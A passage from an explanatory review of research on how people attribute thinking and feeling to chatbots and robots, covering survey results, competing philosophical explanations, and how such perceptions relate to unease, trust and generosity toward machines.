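| Five cognitive items | 5.58 | 5.22 |
| Five emotional items | 2.14 | 2.19 |

The companion video again raised the ratings by about the same amount. Overall, the emotional ratings stayed level and the cognitive ratings fell, even though language models improved over those nine months. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

The two groups of raters were not quite comparable, however. In 2024 the researchers screened people by how much they said they knew about AI, and in 2025 by how often they used language models. The 2025 rule excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, but let in people who knew a good deal about AI and seldom used it, some of whom may have been sceptics.

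Excluding frequent users directly explains at most about a third of the fall. They made up about 8% of the 2024 raters, judging by ChatGPT use. Even if they had all given all five cognitive items a 7, removing them would have lowered the average by only about 0.12. But regular use became more common between the two surveys, so people who still rarely used a chatbot in August 2025 may have been a more reluctant group than those who rarely used one in November 2024.

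The length of the survey may also have affected the ratings. In 2024 people rated reasoning and memory on the same list as hunger and tiredness, and a chatbot's reasoning may look more impressive next to capacities it obviously lacks. The fall is therefore uncertain evidence that the public changed its mind. Emotional ratings stayed level, which is evidence against the idea that people were rapidly coming to see feelings in language models, at least among those who rarely used them.

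### A majority above zero

The best-known evidence for the second reading is an early study, *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024). Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and 67% granted it some possibility of experience. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, describes most participants as attributing at least some form of phenomenal consciousness (felt, first-person experience) to language models, and adds that people more familiar with AI attributed more. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, went further by reporting the possibility as a belief.

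Other survey data from about the same time suggest that few people held that belief firmly. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a repeated survey of a representative sample of Americans, only 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) notes that AIMS measures of perceived mind rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release, and that the researchers ran another wave in 2025.

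*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, for which Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, asked for probabilities instead. Some of the respondents estimated the chance that AI systems had subjective experience at that time, and the chance that they would have it by later dates:

| Date | Researchers, median | Researchers, mean | Public, median | Public, mean |
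|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the public respondents put the chance at 5% or lower. The mean was three times the median because a minority gave much larger numbers. Among the researchers, the mean was twelve times the median. In the estimates for 2100, a minority of firm doubters pulled the mean below the median.

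Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) write in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that lay beliefs about the experience of AI systems often diverge from expert opinion. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public and AI researchers held fairly similar beliefs, though publishing at an AI conference doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness. They differed more over whether difficult work requires experience. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Someone who holds the public's view and then reads a good novel by an AI system has to either give up that view or conclude that the system feels something. If many people conclude that it does, experience ratings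 could rise as AI systems take on such work, without any new evidence about their inner lives.

### One set of answers, two readings

A majority above zero and an average close to zero are compatible. Suppose that 100 people rate a chatbot's capacity to feel from 0 (none) to 100 (full), and answer as follows:

| Rating | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 25 | 10 |
| 50 | 6 |
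| 70 | 6 |
| 90 | 4 |

These invented answers resemble several of the published results at once. Sixty-seven people gave a rating above zero, as in the study by Colombatto and Fleming. Ten gave a rating above 50, which matches the share who called ChatGPT sentient in AIMS. The median is 5 and the mean is about 16, close to the public's estimates in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the mean would be 1.97, not far from the 1.75 for emotional capacities in the survey of 470 raters.

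Hardly anyone in this group gave a rating close to the mean. The ten people with the highest ratings, a tenth of the raters, contribute 780 of the 1,615 points and so account for nearly half of the mean. A headline about the majority or the low average would be accurate but would omit the small group who believe that the chatbot feels a great deal.

The same check works for the published average. Ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 7, so each rating above the minimum exceeds it by one to six points. An average of 1.75 therefore means that between 12.5% and 75% of the emotional ratings were above 1. That could be a small minority or a large majority, so the average cannot rule out the second reading.

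The two readings differ over the 41 of the 100 people in the middle of the table, who gave a 5 or a 10. On the second reading, they grant the chatbot some experience, and on the first, practically none. They might think it has faint feelings, or that there is a small chance it feels something, or they might just dislike choosing the end of a scale.

The physiological ratings make it unlikely that a habit of avoiding the end of the scale generally explains the higher emotional ratings. People with that habit would have avoided the lowest answer for hunger and tiredness as well, but the physiological ratings averaged 1.12, so at most 12% of them were above 1. People were willing to choose the lowest answer when they were sure, so their higher emotional ratings probably express some real doubt or belief.

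However, those ratings may partly reflect perceived thought or will rather than feeling. The emotional factor averaged 1.75 overall, but its items on intentions, thoughts, beliefs, free will and self-awareness averaged 2.14, so the remaining items must average less than 1.75.

An average can also hide opposite responses. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) cites a survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's conversation made some people see more consciousness in it and others less. If the two groups were about equal, the average would barely change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect. The null result for news stories might hide such a split.

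### Degrees, chances and "not sure"

The surveys also asked different questions. A rating of degree and an estimate of probability can both run from 0 to 100, but the same number means different things on each scale. Someone who is certain that chatbots have very faint feelings should answer about 5 to a question about degree and 100 to a question about probability. Someone who sees a 5% chance that chatbots feel as vividly as humans do, and a 95% chance that they feel nothing, would answer 5 to the question about probability but has no obvious answer to the one about degree.

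Yes-or-no questions remove this ambiguity by not recording doubt. If the 100 invented raters had to choose, and everyone above 50 said yes while the six at exactly 50 split evenly, 13% would say yes and 87% no. The 87% would include both people who are certain and people who think the question is fairly open.

A "not sure" option, which AIMS included when it asked whether any existing AI is sentient, lets people express doubt, but they may disagree about how much doubt is enough to choose it. If only those who gave a 25 or a 50 chose it, 10% would say yes, 16% not sure and 74% no. If everyone from 5 to 50 chose it, 57% would say not sure and 33% no. Excluding the unsure from the percentages would make the yes share vary too, since the same ten people would be 12% of the remaining raters in the first case and 23% in the second.

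When a scale has no "I don't know" option, uncertain people are pushed toward a number. Chen and colleagues required an answer from 1 to 7 on every item, even from raters who had no idea whether a language model can imagine things. Dreksler and colleagues offered "I don't know" for some questions about expertise and policy. But when they asked another group of respondents to name the year in which AI subjective experience would reach a given probability, nobody could answer "never". They warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, the public gave a median chance of 25% that AI systems will never have subjective experience, so many people might have wanted to answer "never".

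How a survey defines experience can also affect the answers. AIMS limited sentience to positive and negative experiences. Dreksler and colleagues included perceiving, such as visual or auditory experience, which gives people more ways to say yes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault to generative AI, asked how far such systems can experience "physical or emotional pain". A rater who finds the idea of a chatbot in physical pain absurd might still give it a few points for emotional pain.

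The same study told jurors to think of the AI systems they use in their own lives, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This reduced another common problem, which is that answers depend on a researcher's two-sentence description. But the systems differed from person to person, and the questions came at the end of a study full of hypothetical AI systems, which the jurors had to disregard.

### After meeting a chatbot

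Most of the 470 raters had rarely used what they were judging. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments on whether a brief encounter with a chatbot changes people's ratings. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's writing, and others talked to one. The models included ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA.

People generally saw more mind in the chatbots after a brief encounter with them, according to QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), an article by one of the researchers. Perceived agency rose, but perceived experience rose only in some cases. The article doesn't give the size of these changes, so they may be large or very small.

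Reading selected examples sometimes raised the ratings more than a live conversation did. The researchers think this is because many people asked the chatbot plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, whereas the examples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. People who watch a demonstration chosen to impress them may therefore form a higher opinion of a language model than people who use it for everyday tasks.

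In the second video experiment by Chen and colleagues, some raters answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta before rating language models in general. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People who used Theta first gave lower ratings on the cognitive items than those who rated first, both among those who had seen the companion video (5.41 versus 5.83) and among those who had seen the tool video (4.79 versus 5.33). There was no reliable difference across all four groups combined, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that exposure raises or lowers perceived thinking depending on what the model does.

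People who had used chatbots more before the study also saw more mind in them, as did those with a general tendency to see human qualities in other things. Colombatto and Fleming likewise found higher ratings among people familiar with AI. These findings about familiarity make it less likely that the cognitive ratings fell between 2024 and 2025 because people had grown more familiar with language models. They don't rule it out, since people who are already impressed by chatbots may use them more.

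In Jacobs's thesis, loneliness predicted higher experience ratings for language models, but not higher agency ratings. The link with experience ratings depended on how much people had already used the models. This may be because lonely people have more reason to hope that a chatbot can feel than that it can plan.

The thesis reports that people also rated their own agency and experience higher after seeing what language models can do. Some of the increase for chatbots in the exposure experiments could therefore come from a general change in how people use the scale. Comparing the chatbot with a target that people had not just encountered, such as a dog, would help separate this general change from one specific to chatbots.

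Some of this evidence is also old for a study published in 2026. *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, appeared in March 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots are far more capable today, and fewer people are using one for the first time.

### AI that acts on its own

AI agents can carry out long tasks and start some of them without a new request, whereas a chatbot usually waits for someone to write to it. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, AgentGPT scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT on agency, although these abilities might be expected to raise perceived agency in particular.

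*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which the Sentience Institute summarises, tested the effect of autonomy more directly. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised perceptions of its mind, including cognition as well as emotion, more than describing it as autonomous did. People may assume that a system that feels must also think, but that a system can run itself, as a thermostat does, with little or no mind.

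These were descriptions of an imaginary AI, and people may see a real agent they live with differently. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with people who had set up AI companions to act without being asked. One woman had set her companion to run on a schedule, and it once searched a school's website. She credited the agent with choosing what to do once it was running. People who set up such a schedule know why the agent acts when it does, but they may not know why it looks at one website instead of another, so they can interpret that as the agent's choice.

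Another participant said that AI has no consciousness, but that the companion "feels more like a being with a soul and consciousness". The interviewees had chosen to build companions, so they are not typical. But their answers show a limit of surveys in this area. This participant could honestly give the lowest rating when asked whether the companion is conscious, and the researcher would have no record of what talking to it was like.

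## Why people grant machines thought more readily than feeling

In most surveys, people credit machines with more thinking than feeling, and researchers have explained this in four ways. Some believe it is because machines lack a living body. Others point to which feelings a survey covers, the signals a machine gives off, or what people think machines are for.

Much of the evidence comes from experimental philosophers, who use surveys to test claims that other philosophers treat as obvious. One of these claims concerns the distinction between intentional states, which are about something, like a belief about profits, and phenomenal states, which are felt, like pain. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, notes that some states, such as desires, have been classed as both. If people with no training in philosophy also draw this distinction, they might be granting machines intentional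 states and withholding phenomenal ones. Whether they draw it is one of the main points in dispute.

### The body view

People often describe companies as planning or believing things, even though a company has no body of its own. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural ten sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation, sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, report that average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the five sentences about believing, intending, wanting, knowing and deciding, and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the five about phenomenal states, such as joy and excruciating pain. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the test with 51 students, the ranges were 5.6 to 6.5 and 1.6 to 4.0.

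Knobe and Prinz also tried to isolate the effect of feeling itself. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged only 2.8. They concluded that people think a company can regret something without feeling anything, and that people deny it feelings because of what it is physically made of. But only the first sentence mentions what the regret is about. Adam Arico later varied the two features separately, using sentences such as "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling". According to Reuter, adding the word "feeling" made no difference, while saying what the company was upset about made a substantial one. The gap between Knobe and Prinz's two ratings is therefore weak evidence that people object to attributing feeling as such.

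Another of Knobe and Prinz's results suggests that people don't always think feelings require a living body. They described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people answered 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for the company Acme. Knobe and Prinz suggested that people might object only to attributing feelings to things made up of other agents, which would rule out companies but not chatbots.

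Sytsma and Machery think people may just be responding to differences in behaviour. A company can't smile, laugh or wag its tail. When 22 other students rated sentences about actions, "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2, while "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" averaged 6.2. People may reject a joyful company, like one eating a burrito, because companies don't do such things.

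Knobe and Prinz anticipated this objection. They imagined a Microsoft department that monitors cash flow and warns the other departments when it falls too low, which then stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Such a state would have much the same causes and effects as depression. Sytsma and Machery reply that raters are unlikely to imagine Acme working this way, and that even if they did, the company would not show the outward signs of a depressed person. They recommend comparing things that behave alike.

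In one of Bryce Huebner's experiments, described in Knobe's Scientific American article *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, people read about a robot that acted exactly like a human being. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. Huebner also varied whether the body was human or robotic, and whether a brain or a computer processor controlled it. Ratings of belief did not differ significantly between the four combinations, but ratings of pain were significantly higher for the ordinary human than for each of the other three.

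This is better evidence than the Acme sentences for the body view, because a difference in behaviour can't easily explain it. It also suggests that many people are unsure. Of the 25 who judged a human body with a processor, 11 agreed that it felt pain and eight disagreed. Of the 23 who judged a robot with a human brain, nine agreed and seven disagreed. The groups are small, but neither result suggests that people are firmly convinced only an ordinary living human can feel.

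### The valence view

Sytsma and Machery gave people stories about a simple robot called Jimmy. In one, Jimmy told colours apart, and in another it avoided something that would cause pain. On a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), their answers averaged 5.15 on whether Jimmy saw red, but only 2.54 on whether it felt pain. Philosophers usually class seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenal states, and participants with a background in philosophy mostly denied that Jimmy saw red, with an average of 3.48.

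Sytsma and Machery (2009) concluded in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* that ordinary people do not share philosophers' concept of subjective experience. They proposed that people link it to valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. On this account, people accept that a robot can see red, which is neither, but not that it can feel pain, which is unpleasant. In an experiment consistent with this proposal, people were more willing to say that a robot could smell something neutral than that it could smell vomit or bananas.

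If this is right, machines score low on experience partly because surveys ask about pain and pleasure, the states people would be least willing to grant them. It would also explain why raters in Weisman and colleagues' study readily agreed that a robot can see.

Critics reply that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience of red, or just using visual information to tell red from other colours, which a camera and a program can do. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) takes up this problem. Reuter describes a 2019 study that asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red rather than "saw" it, and the average answer did not change significantly.

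Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *You, Robot*, suspected that people said Jimmy saw the colour because they had no other way to say that it had processed the information. So the researchers let people choose from a list of statements that also included detecting, locating and identifying. Seven of 25 people agreed that Jimmy "saw green", compared with 16 of 28 for Timmy, a human who did the same task.

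In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma found the result for Timmy suspicious. Timmy had correctly picked out a green box, yet barely half of the participants said that he saw green, and only half said that he detected it. Something about the list seemed to discourage people from choosing these answers. Sytsma ran four further studies, gradually changing the wording and order of the statements. The share saying that Jimmy saw the colour or the coloured box rose from 28% in the original to 42%, then to just over half, and finally to a clear majority. The last study left out "detected", one of the alternatives that Fiala and colleagues had wanted to offer, but kept "located" and "identified".

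The finding about colour has therefore held up fairly well, but the valence explanation has not. Sytsma later abandoned it for a "naive" account, in which people think of colours and pains as existing outside the mind. On this account, Jimmy can see red because the box is red, but it cannot feel pain because there is no pain in it to feel. Reuter reports related evidence about badly injured soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. When asked about such a soldier's state during the battle, 70.2% of people said that he has pain but does not feel it, rather than that he has no pain.

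If people think of pain as located in an injured part of the body, they may see nowhere for it to be in a metal arm or a chatbot. This makes the naive account similar to the body view, at least for pain. It is less clear how the naive account would apply to joy or embarrassment, which people don't usually locate in a limb.

### The cue view

On the cue view, people are quickly inclined to ascribe feeling to some machines but decide against it on reflection. Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* that eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour automatically incline people to ascribe conscious states. They call this the AGENCY model, but the name refers to classing a thing as an agent, not to the agency that people rate in surveys.

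Researchers tested the model by having people respond quickly to pairings of mental properties with insects, plants, artefacts and other things. People attributed conscious states only to the kinds of thing that typically display the cues, and they took longer to deny conscious states to these things than to others. The delay matters because someone with no inclination to credit an insect with pain should be able to deny that it feels pain as quickly as they would for a plant.

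This quick process inclines people to ascribe both thought and feeling to machines, so it does not by itself explain why they grant thought more readily. The robot Jimmy interacted with its surroundings and moved in a distinctive way, so people should have been inclined to say that it felt pain. Fiala and colleagues reply that participants had time to reflect, and that it is a platitude in our culture that robots can't feel pain or emotion. On this account, the gap comes from the slower process, in which people apply their beliefs about robots.

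They also expected reflection to make people deny mental states to robots in general. Sytsma objects that a platitude about pain and emotion gives people no reason to deny that a robot can see. Sytsma and Machery had also given participants a three-question test of how readily they override an intuitive first answer, and found no correlation between test scores and answers about whether Jimmy saw blue. Most participants still said Jimmy saw blue when the researchers made the story hard to read by printing it badly, a technique meant to encourage careful thought.

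Evidence on the cues is mixed. People still denied that Jimmy felt pain even though it had a face with changing expressions, but eyes raised experience ratings in the experiment with generated pictures of robots.

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, studied whether people think robots' minds are real. People's positions stayed largely the same after reflection, and substantial numbers were agnostic or thought the minds were real. This counts somewhat against the idea that people routinely stop seeing minds in robots once they reflect. But a considered answer to a survey question already comes from slow thinking, so the study may have missed the quick inclination that Arico and colleagues tried to capture with a time limit.

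### The category view

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* sets out the category view, which centers on people's belief that robots can't feel. Agency fits their idea of a machine as something built to carry out tasks, but feeling doesn't, because they regard it as a defining feature of humans.

In the same study, 193 university students each had a short, scripted counselling session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor looked either machine-like or human-like, and it disclosed nothing, a little or a great deal about its own experiences. Students felt most intimacy with the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, while their ratings of the human-like counsellor generally rose as it disclosed more. The machine-like counsellor also seemed less human when it disclosed a great deal than when it disclosed a little, but the human-like one did not.

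Students did not judge the deeper disclosures to be more inappropriate, so they probably did not penalise the machine-like counsellor for bad manners. A better explanation is that its words did not match what people expect of a machine. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and they measured how human the counsellor seemed rather than how much people thought it could feel. The human-like picture also suggested a human body, so the result could also support the body view.

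The category view also risks being circular. It explains little to say that people deny feeling to machines because they think of machines as things that don't feel. Researchers can test the view only if they can change how people categorise something without changing its material or behaviour. People attribute more emotion to social robots than to economic ones, and this finding is a step towards such a test because the two kinds differ in purpose.

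### A chatbot that talks about its emotions

A chatbot is a useful test of these views because it has no body but can write at length about being sad. The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| View | How people should judge the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Body | It can believe and plan but feels nothing, whatever it writes |
| Valence | It might see a picture, but it can't enjoy it or be upset by it |
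| Cue | Its responsiveness makes people inclined to ascribe thought and feeling, but on reflection they deny the feeling |
| Category | It thinks, as machines should, and its talk of feelings seems out of place |

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey on which features of a language model's writing make it seem conscious. 123 South Korean adults rated 99 AI-written passages for perceived consciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had scored each passage on eight features: reflection on its own thinking, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and subjective expression. They then ran a separate regression for each rater to estimate how that person's ratings changed with each feature when the other seven stayed the same.

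*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that self-reflection, such as "I might be wrong", and expressed emotion raised perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge did. The survey's eight features had a statistically significant relationship with the ratings of 82 people, whom the researchers sorted into seven groups. The same feature raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

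These results favour the cue view over the body view as an explanation of why one passage seems more conscious than another. All the passages came from systems without bodies, so people must have been responding to the writing. But Arico and colleagues did not propose self-reflection as a cue, so the survey extends their view more than it confirms it.

The cue view has more trouble explaining why expressed emotion raised some ratings and lowered others. If expressed emotion automatically inclined people to see feeling, it should rarely lower their ratings. A plausible reason, on the category view, is that some readers take a machine's claim to be sad as imitation and trust it less. Perhaps cues get people's attention, and their beliefs about machines then determine whether they treat the cues as evidence of a mind or as a trick. This combination fits the survey better than either view alone,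 but the survey did not ask people why they gave their ratings.

Supporters of the body view can reply that the regressions explain why ratings differ between passages, not how much consciousness people see in chatbots overall. Someone who is certain that nothing without a body can be conscious might give all 99 passages a 1. No feature can explain ratings that never vary, so this person would be among the 41 people the researchers left out of the seven groups. Those groups may therefore overrepresent people willing to let a chatbot's words influence them.

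The companion video raised ratings of language models' capacity for emotions but hardly changed those for physiological states, which also gives the body view some support. People may think that hunger requires a body but be less sure that sadness does. If so, the body view explains their judgements of physical sensations better than their judgements of emotions.

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* challenges the body view more strongly. It argues that people credit chatbots with more experience than the evidence supports, and many animals with less. To explain this, it proposes a "gate effect", in which people become willing to ascribe experience when they see signs of language, reasoning and self-reflection, and give bodily evidence little weight without them. But when Ladak and colleagues had the same people rate both, even an ant scored far above ChatGPT for experience.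 People could still be underestimating the ant and overestimating ChatGPT, as the gate effect implies, but the ratings suggest that they give much more weight to being an animal than to being able to talk about oneself.

The survey only partly supports the valence view. If people associate experience with pleasant and unpleasant states, as that view holds, expressed emotion should make a system seem more conscious. Self-reflection should have much less effect, because noticing that one might be wrong isn't especially pleasant or unpleasant.

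The word "consciousness" may explain some of the effect of self-reflection. Reuter argues that it isn't an everyday word in the philosophers' sense. Roughly 13,000 of its 21,011 uses in a large collection of American English come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many other languages have no equivalent term. Some raters may have thought the question was about self-awareness, and self-reflection would then raise their ratings even if they thought the chatbot felt nothing. The survey is therefore better evidence about what makes a chatbot seem self-aware than about what makes it seem able to suffer.

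### An experiment to separate the explanations

A more decisive experiment would show everyone the same written conversation but describe its author differently. The author could consist of silicon or living nerve cells, and could be either a computer built to answer customers or a creature that evolved on another planet. The body and category views disagree about two of the four combinations:

| Author of the text | Body view | Category view |
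|---|---|---|
| Silicon computer | Little feeling | Little feeling |
| Computer grown from nerve cells | Feeling | Little feeling |
| Silicon creature | Little feeling | Feeling |
| Creature with nerve cells | Feeling | Feeling |

Huebner's four combinations can't separate these views, because replacing a human body with a robotic one changes both the material and the category.

The same experiment could test the other two views. Half of the participants would read a version in which the author discusses its emotions, and half would read a purely factual one. Some would have to answer within a few seconds. On the cue view, time pressure should make ratings of the four authors more similar, because people would have less time to apply their beliefs about materials or machines. Participants would also rate each author's capacity for neutral experiences, such as seeing red, and for pleasant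 or unpleasant ones, such as joy and pain. If the valence view is right, people should credit all four authors with seeing red about equally, and distinguish between them only on joy and pain.

Some participants might think of the computer grown from nerve cells as a captive animal instead of a machine. A high rating for feeling would then fit both the body view and the category view, so the researchers would have to ask participants what kind of thing they had imagined.

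## What ratings of agency and experience predict

The 2007 survey gave a first reason to rate agency and experience separately, because agency correlated with deserving punishment and experience with being painful to harm. But only one of its 13 targets was a machine, so it gave little evidence about whether the distinction helps predict how much people fear, trust and care about machines. Later experiments have tested reactions to machines directly, often by describing the same machine in different ways.

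### Unease

Gray and Wegner proposed that humanlike robots unsettle people because they seem able to feel. In their first study, they showed 120 people in subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 12 seconds of video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw only the wiring at its back. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. The face also raised perceived experience (1.71 versus 1.30) but not perceived agency (1.87 versus 2.00), and people who saw more experience in the robot felt more uneasy.

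The face could have caused both the unease and the experience ratings without one leading to the other. A second experiment therefore left out the face. Forty-five people read one of three descriptions of an invented supercomputer, the Delta-Cray, and gave these average ratings:

| Description | Perceived agency | Perceived experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
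| Able to plan ahead and control itself | 3.97 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 1.83 | 4.53 | 3.27 |

The comparison slightly favored experience, because the description of feelings raised perceived experience by 3.50 points and the description of planning raised perceived agency by only 2.14. That difference can't explain the result, since unease rose by about 0.59 per extra point of experience and by 0.07 per extra point of agency.

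In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man who was normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel. Unease averaged 1.88 for the normal man, 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 2.88 for the man who couldn't feel. The absence of feeling in a human also disturbed people, so feeling is not unsettling in itself. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when either expectation fails.

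One of Gray and Wegner's own checks doesn't fit this explanation well. They asked 28 other people how well words for agency and experience characterise typical humans and computers. If people mainly expect computers to lack experience, the gap between humans and computers should have been larger for the experience words than for the agency words, but it was about the same. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's emotional expectations differ from the ones they state, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test. They also accept that familiarity probably plays a part, since people already use machines that carry out plans but have never encountered one that feels hunger.

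Later experiments have mostly found the same order. *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues) reports four online experiments in which people read short descriptions of new robots. People found a robot described as able to feel the eeriest, followed by one that could plan and control itself, and then one that was a mindless tool. The effect was weaker when the robot worked in nursing. Agency somewhat unsettled people in these experiments, and the supercomputer study, with about 15 people per description, could easily have missed an effect of that size. Grundke (2024) cites similar findings for smart speakers and self-driving cars.

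*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* reports that researchers have reproduced with chatbots the effect of describing a system as having feelings. It also reviews a study in which people found empathetic virtual characters eerier when they believed the characters were controlled by an AI rather than a person, although they rated them equally humanlike and attractive either way.

Other studies have not found the link, mostly when people could see the machine. In *Robots with Display Screens*, people interacted with a robot that showed a face on a screen, and neither agency nor experience ratings correlated with eeriness. The researchers thought that a robot's apparent lack of sociability mattered more. In virtual-reality experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Ratajczyk found that eeriness depended mainly on appearance. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* describes an analysis of many earlier studies,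 in which telling people that a machine could feel had a negligible effect when they also saw the machine. So the supercomputer result may apply best to machines that people know only through words, such as chatbots, and less to robots.

Kurt Gray later co-authored a study that complicates his and Wegner's theory, *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024). The study generated a series of pictures running from an obvious machine to a fully human-looking figure. People saw the most experience in the most humanlike pictures, which were far from the unpleasant part of the series, so perceived experience alone can't explain the uncanny valley. At the unpleasant picture, perceived experience rose sharply while perceived agency fell slightly, so a mismatch between the two may be part of what disturbs people. Gray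 and Wegner's theory could still account for the humanlike end of the series if people stop expecting a face to lack feelings once it looks human enough.

### Trust and generosity

The pictures came before two games played for money. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the trust game, whatever the first player sends is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player therefore gains only if the second returns more than the first player sent.

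Oudah and colleagues first had 730 people play both games with bots represented by the different pictures. Average gifts in the dictator game rose with perceived experience, and average amounts sent in the trust game rose with perceived agency. But the pictures could also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. In a further experiment with 150 people, they instead varied the description of whether the bot could feel pain and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control.

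People gave more in the dictator game to bots that could feel, whether or not the bots could plan. In the trust game, they sent more to bots that could plan, whether or not the bots could feel. This is hard to explain with a single score for how much mind a bot has, because whichever scored higher, the bot that only feels or the bot that only plans, should receive more in both games.

The descriptions closely matched the games, which may have made the effects stronger than they would be elsewhere. For example, a player might reason that a bot with no ability to plan can't decide to return money. Whether people help a robot in person may also depend on more than the feelings they attribute to it. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which 48 people watched a film while a robot brought them food and later asked for help tidying the room. People who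 saw the robot as acting of its own accord helped it 50% faster.

Colombatto and colleagues studied whether people trust a chatbot to know the answer, which is different from trusting a partner to return money. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults 40 questions each about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. It contradicted their first answer on 39% of the questions, and they switched on 58% of those.

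Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities for intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and ten for experience, such as happiness and fear. Intelligence here is close to agency but includes knowledge and leaves out self-control. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated its intelligence higher switched more often (B = 0.31), while those who rated its experience higher switched less often (B = −1.04).

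The two numbers are not directly comparable, though the second looks more than three times as large. The model also included an interaction, which lets the effect of each rating depend on the other, so each number appears to give the effect of one rating when the other is zero. At the average ratings, the published coefficients imply effects of about 0.43 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience. Ten more points of intelligence would therefore raise the switching rate by about 4.3 percentage points, and ten more points of experience would lower it by about 4.5.

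Suppose one person rates ChatGPT 60 for intelligence and 10 for experience, and another rates it 40 and 30. Both average 35, yet the model predicts that the first will switch about 20 percentage points more often. A single score may have hidden such a difference in the study itself, where participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was. These ratings rose with both intelligence and experience ratings, but had only a weak negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10), perhaps because the opposite associations of intelligence and experience with taking advice largely cancelled out.

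People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to follow its advice.

These are correlations, so they don't establish that seeing feelings in a chatbot makes people distrust it. Most experience ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so the negative relation depends heavily on the minority of raters who gave higher ones. Differences in the quality of the advice probably don't explain the results, because people who happened to get more accurate advice didn't follow it more or rate ChatGPT as more intelligent. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. They add that perceived feeling could matter more, and perhaps help, when the advice concerns relationships or mental health.

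The AI counsellor in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* offers a partial test of that suggestion. A separate group of 41 people read its scripts and attributed more experience to it when it disclosed more about itself. But students' trust in the machine-like counsellor's competence was highest when it disclosed a little, while their trust in the human-like one tended to grow with disclosure. Their feelings of intimacy followed much the same pattern. Signs of feeling can therefore raise or lower trust, even within the same kind of conversation.

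### Threat and moral concern

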